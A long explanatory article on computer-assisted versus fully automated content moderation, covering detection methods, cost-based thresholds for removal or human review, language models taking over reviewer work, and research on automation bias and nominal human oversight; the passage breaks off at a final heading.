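# Computer-assisted and computer-automated decisions in content moderation

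## What it means for a computer to assist or to decide

Content moderation is the work online platforms do to enforce their rules, and the law, on what people post. It includes finding material that may break a rule, deciding whether it does, and acting on the post or the account behind it. Removal is the best-known action, but a platform can also put a warning screen over a post, show it to fewer people, or suspend the account. All large platforms use software for part of this work. Sometimes the software helps a person decide, and sometimes it makes the decision itself, with a person looking at the post only afterwards or not at all.

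A decision is computer-assisted if a person judged the case before the action took effect, no matter how much software was used to find and rank the post. It is computer-automated if software both judged the case and triggered the action. *Uses of Automated Systems*, a chapter from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), makes the same distinction between tools that assist human review and "automated decision making", where no human is in the loop before the decision.

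Platforms automated moderation mainly because of the volume of content. After a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million re-uploads of the video within days. Its systems blocked 1.2 million of them at upload, according to TSPA. People could hardly have watched those one by one before they spread. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when a language model should hand a case to a person, assumes that manual review alone cannot keep up.

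The other reason is the work's effect on moderators. Contract moderators in Kenya sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental health problems. They had viewed disturbing posts for $1.50 an hour, according to *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. Even where a person still decides, software can spare reviewers some of this exposure, for instance by blurring an image until the reviewer needs the detail.

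### From upload to appeal

Suppose a user posts a photograph of a street fight with a line of text across it. If the platform ends up acting on the post, the case passes through six stages, and software can be involved in each.

The first step is detection, in which another user may report the post or software may pick it out, usually in one of two ways. One is hash matching, which turns a file into a short string of characters, or digital fingerprint, and looks for it on a list of fingerprints of known prohibited files. Exact matching finds only identical copies, while perceptual matching also finds close ones, such as the same picture at another size. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) dates PhotoDNA, a matching tool for child sexual abuse material, to 2009. Even known material can be hard to match once it has been edited. Users made more than 800 distinct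 edits of the Christchurch video, and YouTube found that watermarks, logos and changes of size made the copies harder to catch.

The street photograph is new, so it is not on any list. A classifier may still pick it out. Developers train this type of model, typically on examples that people have labelled, to estimate how likely a new item is to break a given rule. The classifier outputs a confidence score, and the platform sets thresholds in advance that determine what happens to items with different scores.

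The next step is to judge the post against the rule. When software does this, the judgement may be just the score or the match itself. A person can also consider things that are not in the file, such as who posted the picture, whether the text condemns the fight or cheers it on, and what happened in that town the night before. Software can help the person by recognising the language and sending the post to a reviewer who reads that language, pulling out keywords, or moving the most severe cases to the front of the queue. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes language models as triage assistants that highlight the relevant policy clauses for a human reviewer.

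If a post breaks the rules, the platform has to choose a sanction, and it can make much of that choice in advance. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses the public moderation log of Bluesky, a social network, to audit its default moderation system. Each harm label that the system puts on a post has a default action: hide the post, warn before showing it, or only display the label. A person choosing a sanction can ask whether it fits the user and the post, while software that applies a fixed rule will repeat it quickly across many cases. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warned in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that violations recorded automatically can accumulate until an account is disabled.

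Software almost always carries out the action, even when a person presses the button. Timing matters at this stage because human judgement counts as prior review only if it comes before the action.

The user should then get a notice, which software can fill in and send. Meta (2026) has launched an AI support assistant that, among other things, helps users understand why a post was removed and how to appeal. The Oversight Board also wants users to know whether a person or a machine made the decision.

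Finally, the user can appeal. Software can sort appeals or rule on them, and a person who reviews one can restore the post. Meta says that people will keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. Human judgement at this stage is later review. It can reverse the removal of the street photograph, but the removal was still automated, not assisted, because software took the post down before a person reviewed it.

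### Finding is not judging

Automated detection happens in both kinds of decision, so its presence does not determine which kind a decision is. If a classifier flags the photograph and a reviewer then looks at it and removes it, the decision is computer-assisted, even though nobody would have seen the post without the classifier.

Platform statistics can blur the distinction between assisting and deciding. YouTube reported that more than 94% of the videos it removed from April to June 2021 came down via "automated flagging". This figure shows where the flags came from, but not how many of those videos a person watched before YouTube removed them.

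Singh and colleagues measured how long after posting each label arrived on Bluesky to infer whether software or people had applied it. The median was 7.1 seconds for the label *porn* and 8.4 days for the label *rude*, and they concluded that the system applies sexual and graphic labels automatically while people are more involved in the subtler ones. The evidence for automation is stronger than the evidence for human involvement, because seven seconds is almost certainly too short for human review, while an eight-day delay could also mean that nobody reported a rude reply for a week.

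### Two kinds of mistake

A person or a computer judging a post can mistakenly take it down when it broke no rule (a wrongful removal) or leave it up when it broke one (a missed violation).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 50 break a rule. A system removes 40 posts, 30 of which break the rule. Its precision, the share of removals that were right, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its recall, the share of all violations that it caught, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The system wrongly removes 10 posts and misses 20 violations.

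Precision and recall are more informative here than accuracy, which is the share of all 1,000 posts that the system handled correctly. Accuracy is much higher, at 97%, but a system that removed nothing would score 95%, because 950 of the posts are harmless.

Precision and recall can differ widely. To measure precision on Bluesky, Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 posts that the moderation service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. To measure recall, they read 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had, which puts recall at about 22%. They judged the posts themselves, and someone with a different idea of rudeness would get different numbers. The figures also cover automated and human labelling together, so they don't measure the software alone.

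### The Pakistani parliament speech

A case from Facebook shows how many reviews a single post can go through. On May 16, 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video of a politician addressing parliament. He recalled what he described as an ancient Egyptian tradition of sacrificing people to control the flooding of the Nile. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), he said conditions in Pakistan would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". He counted himself among the guilty. The arrest of the former prime minister, Imran Khan, a week earlier had set off mass protests, and elections were due. Users shared the post about 20,000 times.

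According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's automated systems identified the post as a possible violation 45 times between June and September, creating reports that sent it for review. Reviewers who handle such reports at scale examined two of them. The first reviewer found no violation, but the second found that the post broke the policy on violence and incitement.

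The outlet's account was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives some accounts additional review, so the post stayed up while it awaited that review. Meta's policy and subject matter experts then cleared it because the outlet had shared the speech to inform people, and the policy makes an exception for raising awareness. Meta referred the case to the Board as a conflict between free expression and safety, and in April 2024 the Board upheld the decision to leave the post up. It added that the threat was figurative in any case.

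This was a computer-assisted decision, because software repeatedly flagged the post and people judged it. They found it hard to judge, and two of them disagreed when applying the same policy to the same video. If the account had not been covered by cross-check, the second reviewer's finding might well have led to the post being wrongfully removed, with a person fully in charge of the decision.

If a system removed posts on the score alone, the same post could plausibly have been removed in June without anyone at Meta looking at it. The call to hang officials was spoken in the video and repeated in the caption and the overlaid text, which could have been enough for a high score. The awareness-raising exception depends on who shared the video and why, and the figurative reading depends on the whole speech and on what the Board's experts knew about how Pakistani politicians talk. A good model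 might pick up some of this, but nobody would have checked whether it had. No person would judge the post until an appeal, and then only if the outlet made one and a person handled it. (The outlet did not submit a statement when the Board invited it to.) Even a successful appeal would leave a gap in coverage of a political crisis.

On Instagram, a classifier trained to find nudity removed pictures of breast cancer symptoms that a user in Brazil had posted for an awareness campaign. Meta's rules allowed nipples in that context, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta improved its detection of signals like this text. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent 2,500 posts to human review that the system would previously have removed. Software still detected these posts, but people now decided whether to remove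 them, so the decisions were assisted rather than automated.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents often describe human involvement in other terms, which the European Commission's expert group on AI set out in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Human-in-the-loop means "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", as quoted in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin. According to the summary, such intervention is often impossible and not necessarily desirable. Human-on-the-loop means that people help design the system and monitor it as it runs. Human-in-command means that people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it.

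Human-in-the-loop moderation is computer-assisted only if the person who can intervene actually judges the case. A moderator who could have stopped a removal but never opened the post has not judged the case, and one who opens the post without the time or authority to change the result gives only nominal review. Human-on-the-loop moderation is computer-automated because the team supervises thousands of decisions without judging any of them beforehand, even if it watches error rates and can switch off the classifier. Human-in-command moderation can include both. For example, a manager might have a classifier decide nudity cases automatically and have reviewers decide threat cases with a computer's help.

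### Borderline cases

When a person reports a post and a machine decides what to do about it, the decision is automated. The person detected the post, but the platform had no one judge whether the complaint was right.

Hash matching is harder to classify, because a person may well have reviewed the original file. TSPA lists among the uses of automation the removal of exact or near-exact matches to content that a platform has already found in violation. Removing a later copy is automated, even if it relies on a reviewer's careful judgement of the first, because the reviewer judged the file and not the new post. This difference hardly matters for child sexual abuse material, since no caption makes the file acceptable. It can matter a great deal for a clip of an attack, because the next person to upload it may be a journalist.

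Bulk action can also make it unclear whether a person judged each post. Software can group similar posts, or all of one user's posts, so that a reviewer can act on them together. If the reviewer removes two hundred posts after looking at three, it is hard to argue that a person judged the other 197.

A second model may also check the first. Kayyali notes that Meta said in January 2025 it had started using large language models for a "second opinion" on some content before taking action. The decision is assisted if that opinion goes to a reviewer who then decides, and automated if the opinion settles the matter without a reviewer.

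Flags that used to go to a human reviewer increasingly go to another model, and the user may notice no difference. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, describes Meta as rerouting human review requests to language models. About half had already been rerouted, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh, and The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) puts the goal at more than 90% of the review workload for some formats by the end of the year.

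People inside Meta disagree about the separate question of whether the model does the job better. The company says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up.

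## How a score leads to removal, referral or no action

A platform can use the same classifier for automated and assisted decisions. Its software can remove the posts with the highest confidence scores, send those with middling scores to reviewers and leave the rest alone. If the platform then lowers its removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, the software will remove every post that scores between those numbers instead of sending it to a reviewer, although the model and the rules have not changed.

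### Where to put the thresholds

The right thresholds depend on the losses from each kind of mistake and from review. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, *a* the loss from a wrongful removal, *b* the loss from a missed violation, and *r* the loss from having a person review the post. The review loss *r* includes the reviewer's time and the mistakes the reviewer will sometimes make. All three losses must be in the same unit, which can be dollars or points on a scale of harm.

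The platform has three options for each post:

- Remove it. This is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *a*.
- Leave it up. This is a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *b*.
- Refer it to a reviewer. This costs *r*, whatever *p* is.

Leaving the post up has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when *p* × *b* is less than *r*, or when *p* is below *r*/*b*. Removing it has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when (1 − *p*) × *a* is less than *r*, or when *p* is above 1 − *r*/*a*. Between those two thresholds, review has the lowest expected loss.

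The two thresholds leave a range of scores for referral only if the cost of a review, *r*, is less than *ab*/(*a* + *b*). If *r* is larger, the platform should never refer a post and needs only one threshold, at *a*/(*a* + *b*), where removing a post and leaving it up have the same expected cost.

Suppose a post's score is the probability that it violates the rules, and a platform assigns a loss of 10 to a wrongful removal, 5 to a missed violation and 1 to a review. To minimize its expected loss, the platform should leave up posts that score below 0.2, remove those above 0.9 and refer the rest to reviewers. For a post at 0.6, the expected loss is 3 if the platform leaves it up and 4 if it removes it, so a review, at 1, is the best option. With no reviewers, the platform would have to remove everything above 0.67, including many posts with a 30% chance of breaking no rule.

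The harm done by a wrongful removal affects only the upper threshold, and the harm done by a missed violation affects only the lower one. A platform that starts to worry more about censorship should raise the upper threshold, and one that starts to worry more about harmful content should lower the lower threshold, though either change gives reviewers more work.

### A language model in the reviewer's place

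If a language model does the reviewing and *r* falls to 0.1, the thresholds move to 0.02 and 0.99, and almost every post in real doubt gets a second look. This platform removes far fewer posts on the first score alone than the one with human reviewers, so it looks more careful, but no person decides anything. The formula includes the cost of a review but not who carries it out, so a wide middle band is evidence of human judgement only if people review the posts in it. That is less and less often true at Meta, which is rerouting review requests to language models.

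A cost of 0.1 is a demanding assumption, because *r* includes the reviewer's mistakes. If a wrongful removal costs 10, even a model that ran for free could make only one wrongful removal per hundred referred posts. A model that made three per hundred could still displace people, because *r* would be 0.3, well under the human reviewer's 1, and the platform would refer everything between 0.06 and 0.97. To learn the model's error rate, the platform needs people to check a sample of its decisions.

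### Both modes on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has long used both automated and computer-assisted decisions. ClueBot NG, a bot built by volunteers, uses a neural network to score new edits for vandalism and automatically reverts the worst-scoring ones. Other tools, such as STiki, have used scores only to rank edits for volunteers known as patrollers. Their reverts are computer-assisted, because a patroller looks at each edit and decides whether to revert it. Edits go live as soon as someone saves them, so both the bot and the patrollers act after publication.

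The operators of ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism on Wikipedia, chose a false-positive rate, the share of good edits that the bot may wrongly revert, and derived the threshold from it. In the bot's approval request, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the rate was 0.25%. Editors posted examples of good-faith edits that the bot had undone, and one remarked that it was discouraging to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal. The reply was that such errors were essentially inevitable, since the amount of vandalism the bot caught depended on the rate. Its maintainers later settled on 0.1%, at which they claimed the bot could detect about 40% of vandalism, leaving the rest to people.

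A tool for patrollers needs a lower cut-off than the bot. A patroller can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, while vandalism that scores below the cut-off may go unseen, so it makes sense to set the cut-off low enough to include, say, 95% of all vandalism. The bot's threshold and the patrollers' cut-off are the upper and lower thresholds of the three-way rule, even if nobody on Wikipedia derived them from that rule.

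The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has since built Automoderator, a tool that any of its communities can adjust. It is unrelated to Reddit's AutoModerator, described below. According to the Foundation, the tool scores edits with "revert risk" models and reverts those above a threshold that each community sets. The Foundation also planned settings for a log-only mode and a limit on how often the tool can revert the same editor. Chris Albon, who describes Automoderator as a tool "we made at the Foundation", recalled in a transcript on archive.tw that the threshold on Turkish Wikipedia was about 0.985.

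If the score is a true probability and 0.985 equals 1 − *r*/*a*, this threshold implies that a wrongful revert is about 67 times as bad as having a volunteer check the edit. The community may never have calculated that ratio, but any choice of threshold implies one.

### What breaks the rule

The three-way rule treats the score as a probability, but a raw score often isn't one. A classifier is calibrated if, among the posts it scores at 0.9, nine in ten break the platform's rule. If only seven in ten do, software that treats the score as a probability will still remove them all, at an expected cost of 3 per post, when a review would have cost 1.

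In principle, inaccurate scores are simple to correct. Reviewers judge a sample of posts at each score level, and developers convert each score into the share of those posts that reviewers found to break the rules. The sample has to include posts that software decided alone, because reviewing only posts with middling scores would not reveal mistakes at either end of the range.

Developers can ask a language model how confident it is. *LLM Performance Predictors* reports that earlier studies consistently found the answers poorly calibrated and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised their confidence and made the calibration worse.

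Even a well-calibrated model can fail on content unlike its training data (distribution shift). Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and ran it on Reddit comments. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. Even at a stricter threshold of 0.93, only 58% of the comments it flagged were toxic. When the researchers tried a version on a live subreddit (one of Reddit's communities), the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms.

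That classifier was small by today's standards, and current language models are trained on far more kinds of text. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that they still have the same weakness, because they judge by "a warped mirror of past language" and not by how a community uses its words now. This seems to overstate the models' limits, since a moderator can explain new slang in the prompt, but somebody has to notice the slang first. Until then the score may give no warning, because the middle band catches only posts with uncertain scores, and a model can give a confident but wrong score to a post containing a word whose meaning changed last month.

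A classifier's score can overstate the probability of a violation when violations are rarer among live posts than in the training set. Developers often train on a much higher share of violations than users post, so that the classifier has enough examples to learn from. If half the training posts broke the rule, a score of 0.9 means that posts like this one are nine times as common among violations as among harmless posts. If only one live post in a hundred breaks the rule, there are 99 harmless posts for every violation, so the odds that this one is a violation are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. In the worked example, the platform should leave such a post up, but software that treats the score as the probability of a violation would put it right at the threshold for removal.

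Even if a bot's false-positive rate stays fixed, a larger share of its reverts will be mistakes when vandalism is rarer. A bot might revert 0.1% of good edits and 40% of vandalism. If 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism, it correctly reverts 2,000 edits and wrongly reverts 95. If only 500 are vandalism, the bot, with the same settings, correctly reverts 200 and wrongly reverts about 100, so one revert in three is a mistake.

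Finally, the costs differ by sanction, user and post, so the thresholds should change with them. The table keeps the cost of a review at 1 and varies the other costs. The numbers are invented, as in the worked example.

| Case | Wrongful action costs | Missed violation costs | Leave below | Act without review above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an ordinary post | 10 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Removing a post that is spreading fast | 10 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
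| Suspending an account | 100 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Adding a warning label | 1 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The warning label has no middle band in which posts go to human review. A wrong label does so little damage here that a review is never worthwhile, so the software should apply the label whenever the probability is above 0.17. A suspension deserves a review in almost every case where the platform is inclined to act. So does the removal of a news outlet's post during a political crisis, though a classifier that sees only the post has no information about how much damage the removal would do.

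The burden of a review can change too. Reviewers can get through only so many posts in a day, and violating posts stay up while they wait in the queue. When reports flood in, each additional review adds more delay than usual, so under the rule the platform should narrow the middle band and let software decide more cases, even though context may well matter most on those days.

### Learning when to hand over a case

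Machine-learning researchers study the middle band as selective classification and as learning to defer. In selective classification, a model may leave a case undecided, and researchers measure what share of cases it decides and how often those decisions are wrong. The three-way rule is a version of this with a separate penalty for each kind of error. In learning to defer, the system also learns which cases reviewers tend to judge better than the model does and refers those to them, so *r* varies from post to post instead of being fixed.

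Suppose a post in Urdu has a 50% chance of breaking the rule. Review by someone who reads Urdu costs 1, as before. A reviewer who relies on a rough translation makes more mistakes, which raises the cost to 3. The platform should refer the post to the first reviewer, but if only the second is available, it should leave the post up, at an expected cost of 2.5. Referral to the second reviewer is the best choice only when the chance of a violation is between 60% and 70%.

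*LLM Performance Predictors*, a paper mostly by researchers at the company Zefr, uses a second model to decide which cases a person should review. A language model first gives one of four answers about a post: no violation, violation, not enough evidence, or unclear policy. The second model then estimates the chance that the answer is correct. It uses the probabilities the language model assigned to the possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it gave one of the two inconclusive answers. If the estimate is below a threshold, the case goes to a person.

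When an answer is inconclusive for lack of evidence, the case goes to senior reviewers, but when the policy is unclear, the platform updates its guidelines or retrains the model. This division is sensible because studying a post for longer may not settle a question that the rules don't cover.

In a test on about 900 judgements of English text by gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, this method sent 148 cases to human reviewers, at an expected cost of $38. The best of the simpler methods, which looks only at the gap between the model's two most likely answers, sent 331, at an expected cost of $132. Trusting the model every time had an expected cost of $127, so by this measure using a poor signal of doubt was slightly worse than having no reviewers. On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages the gains were smaller, and there were hardly any with two of the open models.

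The dollar amounts are somewhat doubtful because the formula counts each avoided error twice. It adds the full loss when an error slips through and subtracts the same loss when a reviewer catches one, which makes escalation look cheaper than it is. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. Without the double counting, a review at that cost would save money only where the model was more likely to be wrong than right. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error they receive. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the dollar amounts because the researchers scored them all in the same way.

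The study estimated what an error costs the platform, based on the revenue lost when users leave. By that measure, wrongly removing a post costs nothing if its author stays. The researchers acknowledge that using fixed costs is a limitation, because real costs vary with severity and with a platform's tolerance for risk.

*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses a different method to detect doubt. Several model agents judge the same post and give their reasons, and the results are sorted into four groups by whether the conclusions agree and whether the reasons are similar. If two agents vote to remove a post, one for a threat and the other for a slur, a simple vote would count that as full agreement. This method treats it differently from a case in which the reasons also match. The researchers want the type of disagreement, and not just its size, to determine which posts go to a human reviewer.

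It is still unknown whether this helps reviewers. The researchers leave for future work a human study of how their method compares with routing by confidence or by votes. They also suggest using panels of different models, which would be a stronger test, since copies of one model may agree only because they share a blind spot.

### Choosing the cases in advance

In all of these methods, software picks the posts that people see. Lai and colleagues instead propose conditional delegation, in which people choose, before the system goes live, which posts the software may decide on. In their version, a moderator looks at how the model handles comments containing a certain word. If it seems reliable on them, the moderator adds a rule to trust the model when it predicts that a comment containing that word is toxic. The model's predictions on all other comments have no effect.

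Lai and colleagues tested the idea with 240 crowd workers. Three groups could see the model's predictions while they searched for words, and two of these also saw explanations of those predictions. The fourth group saw no model output and wrote plain keyword rules, which report every comment that contains the word. Each person had to submit at least ten rules and could earn a bonus that rose with every toxic comment the rules caught and fell with every harmless one.

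The workers were not experts in moderation, but their rules made the model more precise on both sets of comments. On the Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, combining the rules with the model also beat plain keyword rules. One of the most useful words there was "you". It would work badly as a keyword alone, but the model was good at telling attacks from ordinary uses.

On the Reddit comments, conditional delegation did no better than plain keywords. Workers who saw a list of the words that most influenced the model did worse as a group than those who had no model at all. The researchers suspect that the list steered people towards a common swear word that Reddit users often write without malice. The method therefore worked worst where the model was weakest, which is where a moderator would most want to know when to distrust it. The experiment did not penalise anyone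 for toxic comments that no rule covered, so it provides little evidence about missed violations.

Conditional delegation gives people real control over which kinds of cases the model handles, but not over individual comments. If the platform hides a comment as soon as a rule matches and the model predicts toxicity, the decision is automated, as it is with hash matching.

### AutoModerator and the work it creates

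Reddit's volunteer moderators have for years written plain keyword rules for AutoModerator, a tool that Chad Birch built to help him moderate a gaming community and that Reddit adopted across the site in 2015. AutoModerator can delete posts that contain certain words or report them to a moderator, so it supports both automated and computer-assisted decisions. It acts on whether a post matches a rule, not on a confidence score.

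For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others about Automoderator. They found that it made moderation more efficient but also changed the job and could add unnecessary work. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) gives an example from 2016, when people wanted to discuss Donald Trump's recorded remark about grabbing women. A rule against the offensive word would also catch their posts, and they then had to ask the moderators to reinstate the posts.

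Under the three-way rule, that request counts as part of the harm of a wrongful removal. The author loses the post for a while, and the moderator has to do the review that the automation was supposed to save. Missed posts also create work, since moderators have to remove them by hand and then work out how to fix the rule. *ModSandbox* (2022), a study based on surveys and interviews with Reddit moderators, reports that they spent a lot of time monitoring their automated rules and could not estimate what a new rule would do before they switched it on. The researchers built a test environment for making such estimates.

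Moderators may still be better off with the tool. Robert Peck, who moderated two picture communities with millions of followers each, told MIT Technology Review that he would be "lost without it", even though it could read only titles, not images.

Reddit is now moving from keywords to language models. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that new tools, including Rules Hub, will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement functions. Moderators choose which rules the model enforces and what happens when it finds a violation. Reddit gives the options as "send to queue, filter, or remove" (quoted by Social Media Today). Filtering is an automated decision, like removal, if it hides the post until a moderator reviews it, as AutoModerator's filter does.

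This is close to conditional delegation, except that moderators delegate whole rules instead of words. According to Android Authority (2026), they can also test a rule on older posts before turning it on and read logs of why the system acted. These features provide some of what moderators lacked with AutoModerator. More than 700 communities have taken part in tests of Rules Hub, and it is available to newly created communities. Reddit says Rules Hub is not ready to replace the existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

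## When human review can change the outcome

Human review is only nominal when a reviewer has a few seconds, sees the word "violation" above a post and clicks to confirm. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this quasi-automation, in which a person serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated system.

Wagner gives three examples. The driver of a partly self-driving car is supposed to take over in an emergency, but needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately. A border officer is formally free to ignore the passengers an algorithm picks out, but in practice searches them, partly because the police use the searches to calibrate the algorithm. Facebook's contract moderators have a few seconds for each item. One algorithm chooses which complaints reach them and another checks their decisions for consistency. Wagner suspects the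 moderators are there partly to give the impression that people are in charge.

He worries that many legal safeguards apply only to fully automated decisions, so a company could avoid them by adding a person who changes nothing. A later section covers how data protection law addresses this. His account of Facebook relies largely on press reports and other people's research from before 2019, so it is better evidence of how review can become a formality than of what moderators' jobs are like now.

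Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | Example from moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task | A quota of 2,000 posts in eight hours leaves 14 seconds for each, even for a ten-minute video |
| Qualification | The person lacks the skills for the task | A reviewer judges an Urdu speech from a rough translation |
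| Liability | The person bears heavy liability if the system fails | A reviewer is personally liable for a removal that the software proposed |
| Support | The person gets little help with demanding or disturbing work | A reviewer watches violent videos all day without counselling |
| Adaptation | The person has to adapt to the system | A reviewer must choose one of the software's categories, even if none fits |
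| Information | The person cannot see everything relevant | The screen shows a post without the conversation around it |
| Agency | The person cannot change the result, or very rarely does | Only a supervisor can reject the software's suggestion |

Wagner sets no cut-offs for the criteria, so they can only indicate that quasi-automation is more or less likely. Time, qualification, information and authority determine whether a reviewer could change the outcome. Liability is more of a clue to why the company put a person there. Even a well-trained reviewer with plenty of time and full authority may still accept the system's output.

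### How a review screen produces agreement

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two resulting errors: acting on the system's bad advice and overlooking problems it did not flag. A moderator makes the first error by confirming a wrongful removal, and the second by passing a violation because the software did not flag it. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

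A computer's suggestion can have a very large effect on a human reviewer's judgment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

In moderation, the simplest way to produce this bias is to show reviewers the suggested label first, so that they read the post to check an answer instead of to find one. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this on 410 crowdworkers, who tagged passages from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Like moderation, the task involves applying a list of categories to ambiguous text.

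Five people tagged each passage. Without help, a majority chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had picked. When other groups saw GPT-4's tags as suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, whether or not they were told the tags came from an AI. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's tags without help and on 38% when the tags were already highlighted on the screen.

The suggestions did not save time either. People spent 54 seconds on a passage without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain some of the difference. So a generous time limit, Wagner's first criterion, does not guarantee independent judgement. The experiment shows that the suggestions influenced people, but not necessarily that the influence was harmful, because the task was subjective and had no answer key, and some of GPT-4's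 tags may have been better than people's own.

Highlighting the words that most influenced a classifier can make review less uncomfortable, but it may not help reviewers catch the classifier's mistakes. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 people to review 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful, half of which actually were. People felt less discomfort when the screen highlighted these words. They suggest that reviewers could look at a few words without taking in the whole sentence. A reviewer who does this may misjudge a user who quotes a slur to condemn it. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) gave people advice from an unreliable model and found that highlights didn't help them detect its mistakes.

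A review screen can also make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing with it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted errors in some of them. Half the participants only had to say whether a figure was wrong, while the other half also had to correct any figure they marked wrong.

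Those who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). A moderation screen that lets reviewers agree with one click but requires a written reason to disagree might have a similar effect. Whether this is harmful depends on which mistake matters more. If the suggestion is to remove a post, each error the reviewer misses is a wrongful removal.

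People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the planted errors than people who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, and neither did starting with three wrong figures.

Time quotas and quality scores can add to the pressure to accept a model's suggestions. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 85% of the time. If the platform scores reviewers on agreement with the model, a reviewer who copies every suggestion gets 100%. If it scores them on accuracy instead, copying still gets 95%, compared with 85% for working alone. Copying is also faster. A reviewer who copies catches none of the model's mistakes, but an average score barely reflects this because the model is wrong in only one case in twenty.

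### Professional moderators

Most of these experiments used crowdworkers, who have little stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on the kind of task they do at work. The bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing familiar work.

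The most direct evidence on moderators supports the same conclusion. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 English posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with tags on the relevant words, such as the target of an insult. The researchers planted mistakes in the 10% of posts that broke no rule and in another 10% that did break one but came with a wrong explanation.

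The tags made the moderators 1.3 seconds (7.4%) faster per post without a significant change in accuracy, even on the planted mistakes. The policy rule had no effect on speed. Most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt, and some ignored it.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. None of the moderators was a new hire, and they had instructions to judge the post, not the explanation. The tags were mostly right because people had written them. The best model available at the time would have produced much worse tags.

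Wrong explanations can mislead less experienced people. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowdworkers to act as moderators and judge 30 posts, ten of them hateful in ways that are easy to miss. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy on those ten posts by about 7 percentage points, while explanations from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, raised it by about 2. The model's explanations were wrong for four of the ten. One of them described a hateful post as harmless, and 40% of the people who read it judged the post correctly, compared with 55% of those who had no explanation.

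### When the pair does worse than one alone

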